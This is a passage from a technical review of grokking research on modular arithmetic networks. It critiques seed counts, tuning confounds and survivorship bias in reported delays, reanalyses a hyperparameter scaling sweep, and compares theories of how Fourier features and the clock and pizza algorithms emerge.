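When the network can fit with either activation function, GELU's advantage seems fairly stable. On multiplication modulo 97 with a weight decay of 0.001, the average delay was 24,400 updates for GELU and 93,200 for ReLU, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio was similar, 4.3, for addition at half the weight decay, though the task also differed. Activation function and weight decay may therefore affect the delay almost independently on a logarithmic scale, until weight decay is too strong for the network to fit with GELU.

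In another experiment, with one seed per setup, Manir and Rupa credit GELU with a 6.9-fold speedup because a ReLU network took 180,000 updates and a GELU network took 26,000. But the ReLU network had a weight decay of 0.0005, and the GELU network had 0.001. A GELU network at 0.0005 took 54,000 updates, so the speedup at equal weight decay was 3.3-fold. The remaining factor of 2.1 came from doubling the weight decay, and is about what the decay-time law predicts.

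The same experiment led them to propose that a network groks once its weights shrink to a typical size set by its width. Five networks of width 512 grokked at a root-mean-square weight of about 0.022, and one of width 256 grokked at 0.0695. The narrower network also had fewer layers, a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay than the other GELU networks, so the difference can't be attributed to width. The agreement among the five wider networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because their weights fell quickly to a low plateau and would have been a similar size at any late event.

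### Three meanings of "all else equal"

Manir and Rupa compared the four-layer MLP with a one-layer transformer several times. The ratio of the average delays changed each time.

| Comparison | Transformer delay | MLP delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early runs | Not reported | Not reported | 2.18 |
| Customary settings, five seeds | 50,800 | 45,600 | 1.11 |
| Best weight decay for each, three seeds | 24,000 | 25,333 | 0.95 |
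| Best weight decay for each, five seeds | 50,800 | 26,800 | 1.90 |

They discarded the early figure because the transformer had been trained with a poor choice of weight decay and learning rate. Whether any of the other figures compares the architectures with all else equal depends on what "equal" means.

Comparing the MLP and the transformer at the same settings would be useless here, because no weight decay in either sweep worked for both. The MLP grokked at weight decays from 0.00005 to 0.001 and couldn't fit at 0.002, while the transformer failed at 0.01 and grokked from 0.1 to 5. A shared weight decay would make one architecture look incapable, and which one would depend on the value chosen.

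The two weight decay values also aren't directly comparable, because the MLP used plain gradient descent with momentum and the transformer used AdamW. Google's neural network tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, warns against treating two settings as the same because they share a name. Manir and Rupa say the transformer's optimal weight decay is 5,000 times the MLP's, but the difference in how much each update shrinks the weights is about 17-fold after correcting for momentum.

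"Equal" can also mean that each network uses its customary settings. Manir and Rupa got 1.11 this way, although they describe the settings as matched. This comparison is sensible for someone who plans to use the customary settings, but the result partly reflects how well those settings suit each network.

Finally, an experimenter can retune the settings for each network and compare the best results. Google recommends retuning the learning rate when comparing networks of different depths, and considers comparisons of model sizes at a single weight decay uninformative. With retuning, the result depends on how the experimenter searches for the best settings. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) makes this point about optimisers, treating the tuning procedure and its range of values as part of the method being compared. Manir and Rupa retuned only weight decay, leaving each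 architecture at one learning rate.

Tuning has changed comparisons outside grokking too. Researchers had claimed that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each optimiser carefully and found smaller speedups, down to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, succeed at recalling paired items only in a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier comparisons with transformers could have missed.

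Retuning can't correct for a component that only one of the models has. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) traces much of an apparent gap between recurrent designs to a short convolution, a part that mixes neighbouring tokens. Adding the convolution raised recall accuracy by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Manir and Rupa's MLP has a similar advantage because it adds its two inputs, so it never has to learn that their order is irrelevant. Their transformer must learn this because it marks each number's position. The ratio of 1.90 therefore includes the effect of how the numbers enter the network.

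### A best setting picked from three seeds

The ratio in Manir and Rupa's comparison rose from 1.11 to 1.90, which they call their definitive figure, only because retuning made the MLP faster. The transformer's five-seed average was 50,800 at weight decays of both 1 and 5. Manir and Rupa attribute the smaller ratio to the transformer's poor weight decay, but a better weight decay for the slower network should narrow the gap.

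They had chosen 5 for the transformer after three runs at each value in the sweep:

| Transformer weight decay | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, three seeds | 202,667 | 35,333 | 44,000 | 65,333 | 24,000 |

The delays show no clear trend from 0.5 upwards. The best value was also the largest tried, which Google treats as a sign that the search should include larger values. With only three seeds, it may also have come out best by chance.

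Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain, the measured performance of the best candidate is biased upwards because luck helped to select it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement:

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor κ is the typical gap between the best of several candidates and their average, in units of σ. For four candidates with normally distributed results, κ is about 1.03.

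Individual runs at a weight decay of 1 had a standard deviation of about 22,600 updates, so a three-seed average has a standard error of about 13,000. If the four weight decays from 0.5 to 5 were equally good (h² = 0), the fastest of them would look about 13,000 updates faster than it really is, or about 23,000 with the larger spread of the runs at 5. The average for the chosen setting rose by 26,800 updates when Manir and Rupa ran five seeds, so luck could explain most of the original result. The average for the MLP's best setting barely changed, from 25,333 to 26,800, because the MLP's seeds varied less and its weight decays differed much more in their true effects.

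Manir and Rupa were right to run five seeds at the chosen setting, because if they had stopped at three, they would have reported that the transformer was slightly faster. But five seeds are too few to establish the ratio of 1.90. The averages differ by 24,000 updates, with a standard error of about 17,600, so the result is compatible with no difference. Multiplication gave a ratio of 1.42 in the same direction, also with wide uncertainty. An advantage for the MLP is plausible, but its size is unknown.

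### Runs that never grok

All ten runs behind the 1.90 figure grokked. Some runs in the depth experiment didn't, and Manir and Rupa reported how many but left them out of the average delay. By that average, the depth-8 network looks about twice as fast as the depth-2 network, at 33,333 updates against 72,000. The shallower network looks better in other summaries of the same runs.

| Summary | Depth 2 | Depth 8 |
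|---|---|---|
| Grokked | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean delay, successful runs only | 72,000 | 33,333 |
| The same, with training stopped at 200,000 updates | 26,000 | 33,333 |
| Mean delay, failed runs counted up to 400,000 updates | 137,200 | 179,200 |
| Median delay, failed runs ranked slowest | 32,000 | 48,000 |
| Total updates per successful run | 174,000 | 302,000 |

The average delay counts only networks that grokked, so it can improve when a network does worse. One depth-2 network grokked after a delay of 210,000 updates, which raised its group's average. If training had stopped at 200,000 updates, that run would have counted as a failure and been left out of the average, and the depth-2 networks would have appeared to grok almost three times as fast.

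The problem is familiar in the study of algorithms, where experimenters often cut off slow runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017) reports that 11% to 38% of the results in its experiments were cut off, and warns that discarding them can cause sizeable bias. Counting each failed run as if it had succeeded at the update budget reduces the bias but still understates the delay, because the run would have needed longer.

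*IOHanalyzer* (2020), a tool for analysing optimisation algorithms, includes a version that counts each failure as a multiple of the budget. It also includes the measure in the last row of the table, which estimates the total training needed when every failure is followed by a restart with a new seed. With the median, there is no need to choose a penalty if more than half of the runs succeed.

Hampton and colleagues report that 8 of their 25 ordinary one-layer transformers grokked within 50,000 epochs. They give a mean of 37,350 epochs for the successful runs and 45,952 for all 25, with failures counted as 50,000. In Manir and Rupa's activation experiment, tanh seems slightly faster than ReLU at the lighter weight decay, averaging 188,000 updates against 196,800. But only two of the five tanh networks grokked, and counting the other three as 400,000 raises the tanh average to about 315,000.

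None of these summaries makes up for having only five seeds. Ootani varied only the number of processor threads, which affects how the computer rounds its sums. The outcome flipped for 49 of 300 seeds, while the overall success rate hardly changed. A single flip could make the success counts at depths 2 and 8 equal.

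## What does a sweep over data, width, learning rate and weight decay together show?

Manir and Rupa ran only three of the eight combinations of settings that could explain why their second set of four-layer networks grokked. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained a network with every combination of four data fractions, three widths, four learning rates and four weight decays. Kataria ran this grid on both addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, for a total of 384 configurations.

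Each network was an MLP with two hidden layers of ReLU units. The width H set the size of both the hidden layers and the embeddings of the two numbers. Kataria trained each configuration with AdamW on one random seed, for at most 150,000 full-batch updates. Training diverged in 28 runs, which had high learning rates and low weight decay. Of the 356 runs that completed, 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy.

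Kataria counts all 297 runs as grokking, although some generalised only 100 updates after fitting the training set. Liu and colleagues would call those faster runs comprehension. The sweep therefore measures how long networks take to generalise, whether or not there is a long delay after fitting.

### What doubling each setting does

Kataria fitted one formula to the 297 successful runs:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

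T is the number of updates from the start of training to 95% held-out accuracy. Doubling a setting multiplies T by 2 raised to that setting's exponent. The exponent for the data fraction D is −2.04, so doubling D multiplies T by 2^(−2.04), or 0.24, and the network generalises about 4.1 times as fast.

| Setting | Levels | Exponent and standard error | Doubling divides T by | Going from lowest to highest level divides T by |
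|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data fraction D | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.97 | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 | 11 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Learning rate η | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Width H | 128, 256, 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T (R² = 0.732). Kataria concludes that data matters most and width least, which is true per doubling. But D can't exceed 1, and its four levels span less than two doublings, while the learning rates and weight decays each span almost five. Over the sweep's ranges, weight decay has nearly as large an effect as data, and its rank correlation with T is stronger (−0.52 against −0.41). The ranking depends on which changes we compare, as in Northcott's example of fertiliser and breed.

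It also depends on whether we count updates, examples processed or total computation. With full-batch training, doubling the data doubles the number of examples in every update, so the total number of examples processed falls only by about half. Doubling the width saves a sixth of the updates but roughly quadruples the computation in each one, so total computation rises to about 3.3 times as much. Kataria nevertheless derives a "compute-optimal" width that grows with the computing budget. If wider networks always need more computation to grok, the narrowest network in this sweep needs the least, and the derived width is just the width that would use up the budget.

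The data exponent is fairly stable within the sweep. It is −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stays between −2.15 and −1.88 when the accuracy threshold moves from 85% to 99%. But it may not hold for smaller datasets. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) fits the generalisation time of another network as

T = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ · r^(−7.73) + 1,443

where r is the share of pairs in the training set, which has to be a percentage for the times to make sense. Going from 20% to 40% of the pairs then divides the time by about 51, while going from 30% to 60% divides it by only 3.8, close to Kataria's figure. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) also reports very long grokking times near the smallest amount of data that works, which makes that amount hard to locate. Kataria's lowest data fraction was 0.3, so a sweep that started at 0.2 could have produced a much steeper exponent,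 or many more runs that hit the limit.

### Reading an interaction

The simple formula gives each setting the same exponent everywhere in the grid. To relax this, Kataria added the six products of pairs of logarithms and a term for the task, which raised R² to 0.821. The task term accounts for some of the improvement. Four of the six interactions were significant. (The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error.)

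| Interaction | Coefficient | t | Meaning of the sign | Kataria's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D × η | +0.50 | 6.3 | With more data, a higher learning rate helps less | It helps more |
| H × η | +0.35 | 6.2 | In wider networks, a higher learning rate helps less | It helps more |
| D × λ | +0.38 | 5.3 | With more data, stronger weight decay helps less | The same |
| H × λ | −0.23 | −4.1 | In wider networks, stronger weight decay helps more | It helps less |

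To see what a sign means, collect the terms of log T that contain log η:

−0.50 log η + 0.50 log D · log η + 0.35 log H · log η

The exponent of the learning rate is the slope of log T against log η. Differentiating gives

−0.50 + 0.50 log D + 0.35 log H

More data makes this sum larger, which brings a negative exponent closer to zero. A higher learning rate therefore saves proportionally less time when there is more data, which is the reverse of what Kataria describes. The same steps give the other three entries in the table, and Kataria's description matches the sign only for D × λ.

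Putting numbers into the slope requires knowing where each logarithm counts as zero. If log H is the raw logarithm, the −0.50 applies to a network with a single unit. At a width of 256 and D = 0.3, the exponent would then be +0.84, so a higher learning rate would slow grokking, contradicting the simple formula. The logs are probably centred, meaning that Kataria subtracted each one's average first. The main effects in the printed interaction formula are identical to those in the simple one, which is roughly what centring produces in a balanced grid. The average logs correspond to D ≈ 0.57 and H = 256, so the exponent becomes

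−0.50 + 0.50 log(D/0.57) + 0.35 log(H/256)

At a width of 256, the number of updates scales with the learning rate to the power −0.82 when the data fraction D is 0.3, and −0.23 when D is 0.97. Doubling the learning rate therefore reduces the number of updates by 43% at D = 0.3 and by 15% at D = 0.97.

These figures assume natural logs. Kataria doesn't state the base, which affects an interaction coefficient but not an ordinary exponent. The t-values are more consistent with natural logs. A coefficient of 0.50 with t = 6.3 has a standard error of 0.08. Given the number of runs, the levels tested and the residual scatter, the standard error should be about 0.07 with natural logs and 0.17 with base 10. If the logs were base 10, the exponent would run from −0.64 to −0.38, a smaller change in the same direction.

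The signs and descriptions don't match, and the mistake could be in either the descriptions or the printed coefficients. The conference listing of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* shows no correction. Kataria gives a repository address for the run logs, and refitting the coefficients to them would settle which is wrong. For H × η, the printed sign is easier to believe, because a learning rate that suits a narrow network can be too large for a wide one.

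### When data is scarce, the decay-time law returns

Kataria's average exponents for η and λ, −0.50 and −0.64, seem to conflict with the decay-time law of Pracher and colleagues, which puts both at −1. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, report the same inverse scaling as Pracher and colleagues over 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and a parity task.

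The interactions explain much of the difference. The exponents below hold the other settings at their average logs.

| | D = 0.3 | D = 0.97 | H = 128 | H = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of η | −0.82 | −0.23 | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Exponent of λ | −0.88 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.80 |

Both exponents are close to −1 with 30% of the pairs but far from it with 97%. Truong and colleagues model only the delay between memorisation and generalisation, whereas Kataria's T also includes the time needed to fit the training set. When data is plentiful, the delay can be as short as 100 updates, so weight decay has little to shorten. The average exponents combine networks that have a long delay before weight decay takes effect with networks that have almost no delay.

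### A width effect that changes sign

The average exponent for width, −0.27, hides a bigger difference. The H × η interaction makes the effect of width depend on the learning rate. At the average weight decay, the coefficients imply:

| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of width | −0.87 | −0.48 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| Change in T when width doubles | −45% | −28% | −4% | +25% |

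Wider networks grok much faster than narrower ones at the lowest learning rate, at almost the same speed at 0.01, and more slowly at 0.03. An experimenter who varied only width would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which learning rate they used. This is a crossover interaction, and Kataria's conclusion that capacity has little influence on timing averages over effects in opposite directions.

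The reversal at a learning rate of 0.03 is less certain than the trend. By a rough calculation, the positive exponent is about 2.6 standard errors above zero, but the model assumes that the exponent is linear in log η, and the runs that diverged at high learning rates are missing from the fit. Fitting the runs at 0.03 separately would be a better test. The weakening of the width effect between 0.001 and 0.01 depends much less on the assumption of linearity.

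### Is there a boundary at λ = 1?

Kataria also mapped the share of runs that grokked at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. At weight decays of 1 and 3, nearly all runs grokked at every learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% grokked, and success depended on the learning rate. Kataria conjectures that below a critical weight decay near 1, the memorising solution is stable, so generalisation is "structurally suppressed" however long training lasts.

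The counts cast doubt on a boundary at a weight decay of 1. Only 192 of the 384 configurations had a weight decay of 1 or more. Even if all of those grokked, at least 105 of the 297 successes had a weight decay below 1, which is 55% of the configurations in that range. If the 28 diverged runs were all in that range, at least 64% of the completed runs there grokked.

Kataria's own repeat runs point the same way. Each configuration in the table below had five seeds, and all five grokked.

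| Task | D | H | η | λ | Mean T | Decay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 0.5 | 128 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 13,120 | 3.9 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 512 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1,360 | 4.1 |
| Division | 0.3 | 256 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 11,060 | 10.0 |
| Addition | 0.3 | 128 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 5,660 | 17.0 |

The network with a weight decay of 0.1 needed less than a tenth of the update budget. Networks trained on less data needed a longer decay time, as the earlier results on scarce data suggest.

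The limit of 150,000 updates explains some of the failures at low weight decay. At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, a full run reaches a decay time of only 15. If the last network in the table still needed 17 at those settings, it would take about 170,000 updates to grok and would count as a failure. But at the same weight decay and a learning rate of 0.03, a full run reaches a decay time of 450, so failures there must have another cause, such as unstable training.

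Kataria found no significant η × λ interaction. The boundary for one setting can still depend on the other, because a run succeeds whenever the two effects together bring T below the update budget, even if they simply add up in logarithms. Setting T equal to 150,000 in the simple formula and solving for the weight decay gives

λ ∝ η^(−0.50/0.64) = η^(−0.78)

The smallest weight decay that works therefore falls sixfold when the learning rate rises tenfold, and 14-fold across the sweep's full range of learning rates. A weight decay of 1 could look like a universal threshold because it is above this minimum at all four learning rates. A weight decay of 0.1 could be above the minimum at only some of them.

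The same formula implies that doubling the update budget lowers the required weight decay almost threefold, about one step on Kataria's grid. The sweep used only one update budget, so testing whether grokking is impossible below a fixed weight decay would require extending the failed runs. The sweep is also weak evidence that the boundary is sharp, because neighbouring weight decays differ by a factor of about three and each cell of the map combines four data fractions, three widths and two tasks, which have different boundaries under the formula.

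Kataria supports the conjecture with measurements of the weights in 20 configurations. In the 14 with a noticeable delay, the weights were always smaller at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. This is consistent with weight decay controlling the speed of generalisation, but the result isn't specific to λ = 1. If nothing opposed the decay, any positive λ would shrink the weights to 42% of their size after a decay time of 0.87, and a smaller λ would take longer to do so.

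### Slow, failed and diverged runs

The exponents come only from runs that generalised within 150,000 updates, and leaving out the rest can bring them closer to zero. Suppose T is exactly proportional to 1/λ, and two networks take 40,000 and 80,000 updates at a weight decay of 0.3, for reasons the formula doesn't include. At a weight decay of 0.1, they would need 120,000 and 240,000, so the second would exceed the limit and be left out of the fit. The geometric mean time among successful runs would then rise from about 57,000 to 120,000, giving an exponent of −0.68 instead of the true −1.

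Kataria checked for this problem with a survival model, which treats a failed run as evidence that its grokking time exceeds 150,000. The model covered all 356 completed runs, and its coefficients had the same signs as the original exponents. Its concordance index was 0.71, which means it correctly predicted which run would grok first in about 71% of the pairs it could compare, versus 50% for guessing. Kataria doesn't report the coefficients' values, so the check supports the direction of each effect but not the sizes of −0.50 or −0.64. The model also assumes that every failed run would eventually grok, which may be wrong for a network that can't fit its training set.

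This model's shape parameter was 1.4, which means that among runs that haven't grokked yet, the chance of grokking at the next update rises slowly over time. Kataria says this indicates that a network speeds up once its transition begins. But the parameter describes how grokking times vary between runs. A group of networks that each progress at a constant pace, some slightly faster than others, can produce the same pattern.

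Both analyses exclude the 28 diverged runs, which came from the corner of the grid with high learning rates and low weight decay. That corner contributes directly to the η × λ interaction, so the lack of a significant interaction applies only to runs that stayed stable. A researcher choosing settings would also want to count divergence as a failure, since fast grokking is of little use if many runs diverge.

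A run still counts as a success if its held-out accuracy falls after first exceeding 95%. Hampton and colleagues trained some of their networks for the full 50,000 epochs, which let them record such relapses separately.

### One seed per configuration

Using a single seed per configuration adds little error to the exponents. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8%. Each exponent is estimated from nearly 300 runs, so this random variation mostly averages out. It is also small compared with effects that change T five- or tenfold.

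The worst case is less clear. Kataria gives a maximum of 18%, for a configuration with weight decay 0.1 and learning rate 0.001, but the table of repeat runs doesn't include that configuration. It does include a division network with width 512, D = 0.97, η = 0.01 and λ = 3, whose standard deviation was 238 updates, or 68% of its mean of 350.

Only four of that network's five seeds grokked, and the mean of 350 updates seems to exclude the one that didn't. The other means in the table are consistent with times recorded every 100 updates, and four such times can average 350 but five can't. Including the fifth run would have made the spread far larger, and that run failed at a weight decay well above the supposed boundary.

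Such outliers matter most for individual cells of the map. Kataria also drew separate maps for each task and width, in which each cell holds only four runs, one per data fraction, so one different outcome changes the cell's grokking rate by 25 percentage points. In one of Ootani's setups, all ten seeds grokked, but the transition came anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760. In the same study, 86 networks grokked on a CPU and 85 on a GPU over 100 matched seeds, although an early single-seed comparison had suggested that running on a GPU suppressed grokking.

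The fitted formula is more useful for rough planning than for predicting a single run. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking* recommends it for setting computing budgets without pilot runs. To test the version with interactions, Kataria removed all runs at one level of a setting, refitted the formula and predicted the times for the removed runs. The median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, depending on the setting, but one prediction in ten was off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. Truong and colleagues wait until a network has memorised its examples and predict using measurements from that point, with a mean error of about 35%. Neither study's error figures include the chance that a run diverges or never groks.

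## Can a single ablation misidentify the cause of Fourier features?

Someone who runs an ablation on Fourier features may be asking any of four questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Do periodic features appear? | Share of a unit's energy at its strongest frequency |
| How few frequencies carry them? | Share of the embedding's energy in its five strongest frequencies |
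| Which algorithm uses them? | How the output scores depend on a − b |
| Does the network generalise? | Held-out accuracy |

Energy here means the squared strength of a pattern. The first two measures are easy to confuse. Suppose every unit in a network for addition modulo 97 has a perfect single-frequency pattern, and the units are split equally among the 48 frequencies. The first measure is then 100%, but the five strongest frequencies hold only 10% of the energy. A high score on the second measure can also be misleading. An embedding that places each residue a at the number a lies on a straight line, yet by direct calculation 89% of its variation falls in five frequencies.

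Periodic features and generalisation can also occur without each other. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reports weak Fourier structure in networks that never generalised under its symmetric split, and a network can add correctly without any periodic features.

### Does modular addition require periodic features?

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that stores the whole addition table, using two hidden units for each pair of numbers. No frequency dominates its weights. However, it is a poor alternative to the networks trained in the paper, because it needs 10,082 hidden units for modulus 71 and they had 500.

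With ReLU units there is a far smaller alternative. Let s be the ordinary sum a + b, and give the network three hidden units:

ReLU(s), ReLU(s − p + 1), ReLU(s − p)

The first unit's output, minus p times the second's, plus p times the third's, gives r, which equals s if s is below p and s − p otherwise. If the output layer gives each candidate answer c the score 2cr − c², then c = r scores highest. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the units produce 9, 3 and 2, so r = 9 − 21 + 14 = 2. The answer 2 then scores 4, and its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 3. This network answers every question correctly without using a circle, so something about training must favour the periodic solution.

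The structure of the task still determines which patterns training favours. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why from the statistics that drive the earliest updates. Each row of the addition table is the row above it shifted by one place, and shifting a wave over the residues changes only its phase, not its frequency. In their equations, which assume small starting weights and a complete, correctly labelled table, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others. When they applied the same method to XOR, an operation on binary digits, trained networks showed the predicted frequencies.

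Morwani and colleagues also trained networks to combine permutations of three, four or five objects instead of doing modular addition. Units in these networks again specialised, this time in the permutation equivalents of frequencies. Together with the XOR result, this is good evidence that the cyclic structure of addition determines the kind of feature a network learns.

The input encoding also affects which Fourier features a network learns. The usual encoding gives every frequency the same strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead encodes each number modulo 20 as a shifted copy of one template, made of three cosine waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A two-layer network with squaring units learned its Fourier features one at a time. In such an experiment, the encoding limits how many frequencies there are to learn, regardless of the optimiser or weight decay.

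### Why does each unit settle on one frequency?

One explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score. Morwani and colleagues asked which network has the largest worst-case margin for a given total weight size. They considered networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units and measured the margin over the complete addition table. They proved that each unit in the largest-margin network must use a single frequency, and that the network must use every frequency at least once.

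The first result holds because a unit has three sets of weights, one for each input number and one for the output. Its contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the three strengths at that frequency. Splitting the unit's energy equally between two frequencies divides every strength by √2, so each product is about 0.35 of the single-frequency value. The two products add up to only 0.71 of that value, so the unit contributes more to the margin when it concentrates on one frequency.

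The network as a whole benefits from using a variety of frequencies. If all frequencies are equally strong, their cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. For modulus 7, using all three frequencies puts the correct answer 3.5 above the closest wrong one, or 1.17 per frequency. Using only the first two puts it 1.6 above, or 0.80 per frequency. The theorem thus predicts that each unit uses one frequency and that the network as a whole uses them all.

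Trained networks came close to this prediction. With squaring units and a penalty matched to the theorem, almost all of each unit's energy was at one frequency. With ReLU units and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the typical share was about 90%. In both cases the units were spread almost evenly among the frequencies. The proof covers only the best possible network as the penalty shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find that network.

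Another explanation is based on how the weights grow. In the theories of Wang and colleagues and of He and colleagues, each of the three strengths grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a frequency that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead. According to He and colleagues, in each unit the frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-aligned phases comes to dominate.

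Both explanations predict single-frequency units, so finding such units doesn't show which is right. In the margin account, pressure towards small weights selects the features, but in the growth account the product of strengths can select them without that pressure.

### Is weight decay necessary?

At least one kind of network learns periodic features without weight decay. *Grokking modular arithmetic* trained a two-layer network with squaring units on 49% of the pairs modulo 97, using plain gradient descent and no explicit regularisation. The network grokked, and its weights became periodic. Their overall size started to grow when grokking began, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' transformer shrank. AdamW and other forms of regularisation made grokking faster and reduced the amount of data needed.

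An experimenter who saw only this result might conclude too quickly that small weights and large margins have nothing to do with Fourier features. Gradient descent can increase the margin even without explicit weight decay. However, the proofs that Morwani and colleagues cite for this effect apply to losses such as cross-entropy, and this network used squared error, so the growth account is the more natural explanation here.

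Wang and colleagues give weight decay a different role, as a threshold that a frequency must pass to survive. In the simplest case, the three strengths are equal and their phases agree. Their common value r then changes at the rate

Cr² − λr

where C is a positive number that depends on the data and the activation function. The frequency grows if r is above λ/C and dies away if it is below. Stronger decay raises the threshold, so fewer units survive. Without decay there is no threshold, and even a weak frequency can grow. Weight decay therefore filters the periodic features in this theory but doesn't create them.

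They trained networks at four levels of decay on 80% of the pairs, with random labels on a tenth of the training examples.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training examples | Randomly labelled training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted | Fitted | Accuracy near 0% |
| 0.0001 | Fitted | Fitted | Accuracy near 100% |
| 0.0005 | Fitted | Ignored | Network generalises |
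| 0.001 | Not fitted | Not fitted | Network fails |

The first two rows alone don't prove that weight decay is necessary, because the network of Doshi and colleagues generalised without it even with 35% of its labels wrong. The failure at zero decay must also depend on something else. The studies differed in their activation functions and starting weights, among other things.

The table also reports accuracy, which can be used to answer the fourth question but not the first. According to the theory's equation, periodic patterns should be able to grow at zero weight decay, so the network that failed might contain Fourier features whose effect on its output is hidden by a memorised solution. Measuring the frequencies in its units, or its accuracy when only the strongest frequencies are kept, would test this.

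Wang and colleagues tracked individual units in networks trained with weight decay. Most units shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had unusually pure frequencies. Their growth came mainly from correctly labelled examples. This fits the idea of a filter, though the margin account also predicts that the surviving units will have pure frequencies.

### How much of the table must the network see?

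He and colleagues obtained their single-frequency units by training on the complete table for modulus 23. They held out no questions, so there could be no delayed generalisation. Fourier features can therefore appear without grokking. With too little data, training can end in memorisation instead.

Periodicity also develops more gradually than accuracy. *Grokking modular arithmetic* measures it by squaring the share of a unit's energy at each frequency and adding up the results. The total is high if a few frequencies dominate and low if the energy is spread out. Under AdamW, the average over units rose slowly from the start of training, rose faster around grokking, and kept rising after held-out accuracy reached 100%. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports a similar steady rise in a network that added four numbers modulo 11. An ablation that stops training early could show weak Fourier features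 in a network that hasn't generalised, and one that measures periodicity at grokking would underestimate its final level.

The amount of data needed for generalisation may depend on both how a network learns features and how large its weights are. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the early stage of training, when a network behaves like a model with a fixed kernel. They proved that such a model needs at least a constant fraction of the table to achieve a small error if it treats all the symbols alike. They also proved that two-layer networks with squaring units can generalise from substantially fewer examples, provided they fit the training set and none of their weights is too large.

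Their experiments showed networks leaving the fixed-kernel stage only after they had overfitted. *Grokking modular arithmetic* likewise states that models with fixed random features don't grok modular tasks. Models other than neural networks can still grok them. He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mallinar and colleagues of grokking in models trained without backpropagation, the usual method for computing a neural network's gradients. Those models get their features from the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which directions in the input most affect the output. Grokking may therefore depend on whether features are fixed or learned, whatever the type of model.

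### Two algorithms with the same circles

Networks that represent numbers as points on a circle can add them in different ways. The rotation described by Nanda and colleagues multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, which adds their angles, like turning a clock hand. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm and describe an alternative, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle.

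The average lies inside the circle, and its position shows which slice of the pizza, and so which answer, the pair belongs to. If the two points are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the centre and the direction is hard to read. The scores for a candidate answer c are:

| Algorithm | Score |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |

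The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm's confidence depend on the distance between a and b. Modulo 7 with frequency k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. With k = 2, it is 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 5 + 1, so a second frequency can help with sums that the first handles badly.

Zhong and colleagues found both the clock and pizza algorithms in one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 59. In one network, they replaced attention with a constant, so each token took in information from both positions equally. When they isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network answered 33% of the questions correctly with one circle and 91% with three. A network with ordinary attention needed three circles to reach 100%.

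They then varied attention and width together. An attention rate of 1 meant ordinary attention, 0 meant constant attention, and values in between mixed the two. At a width of 128, networks changed from pizza to clock as the attention rate increased. In wider networks the change came at a higher attention rate, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line.

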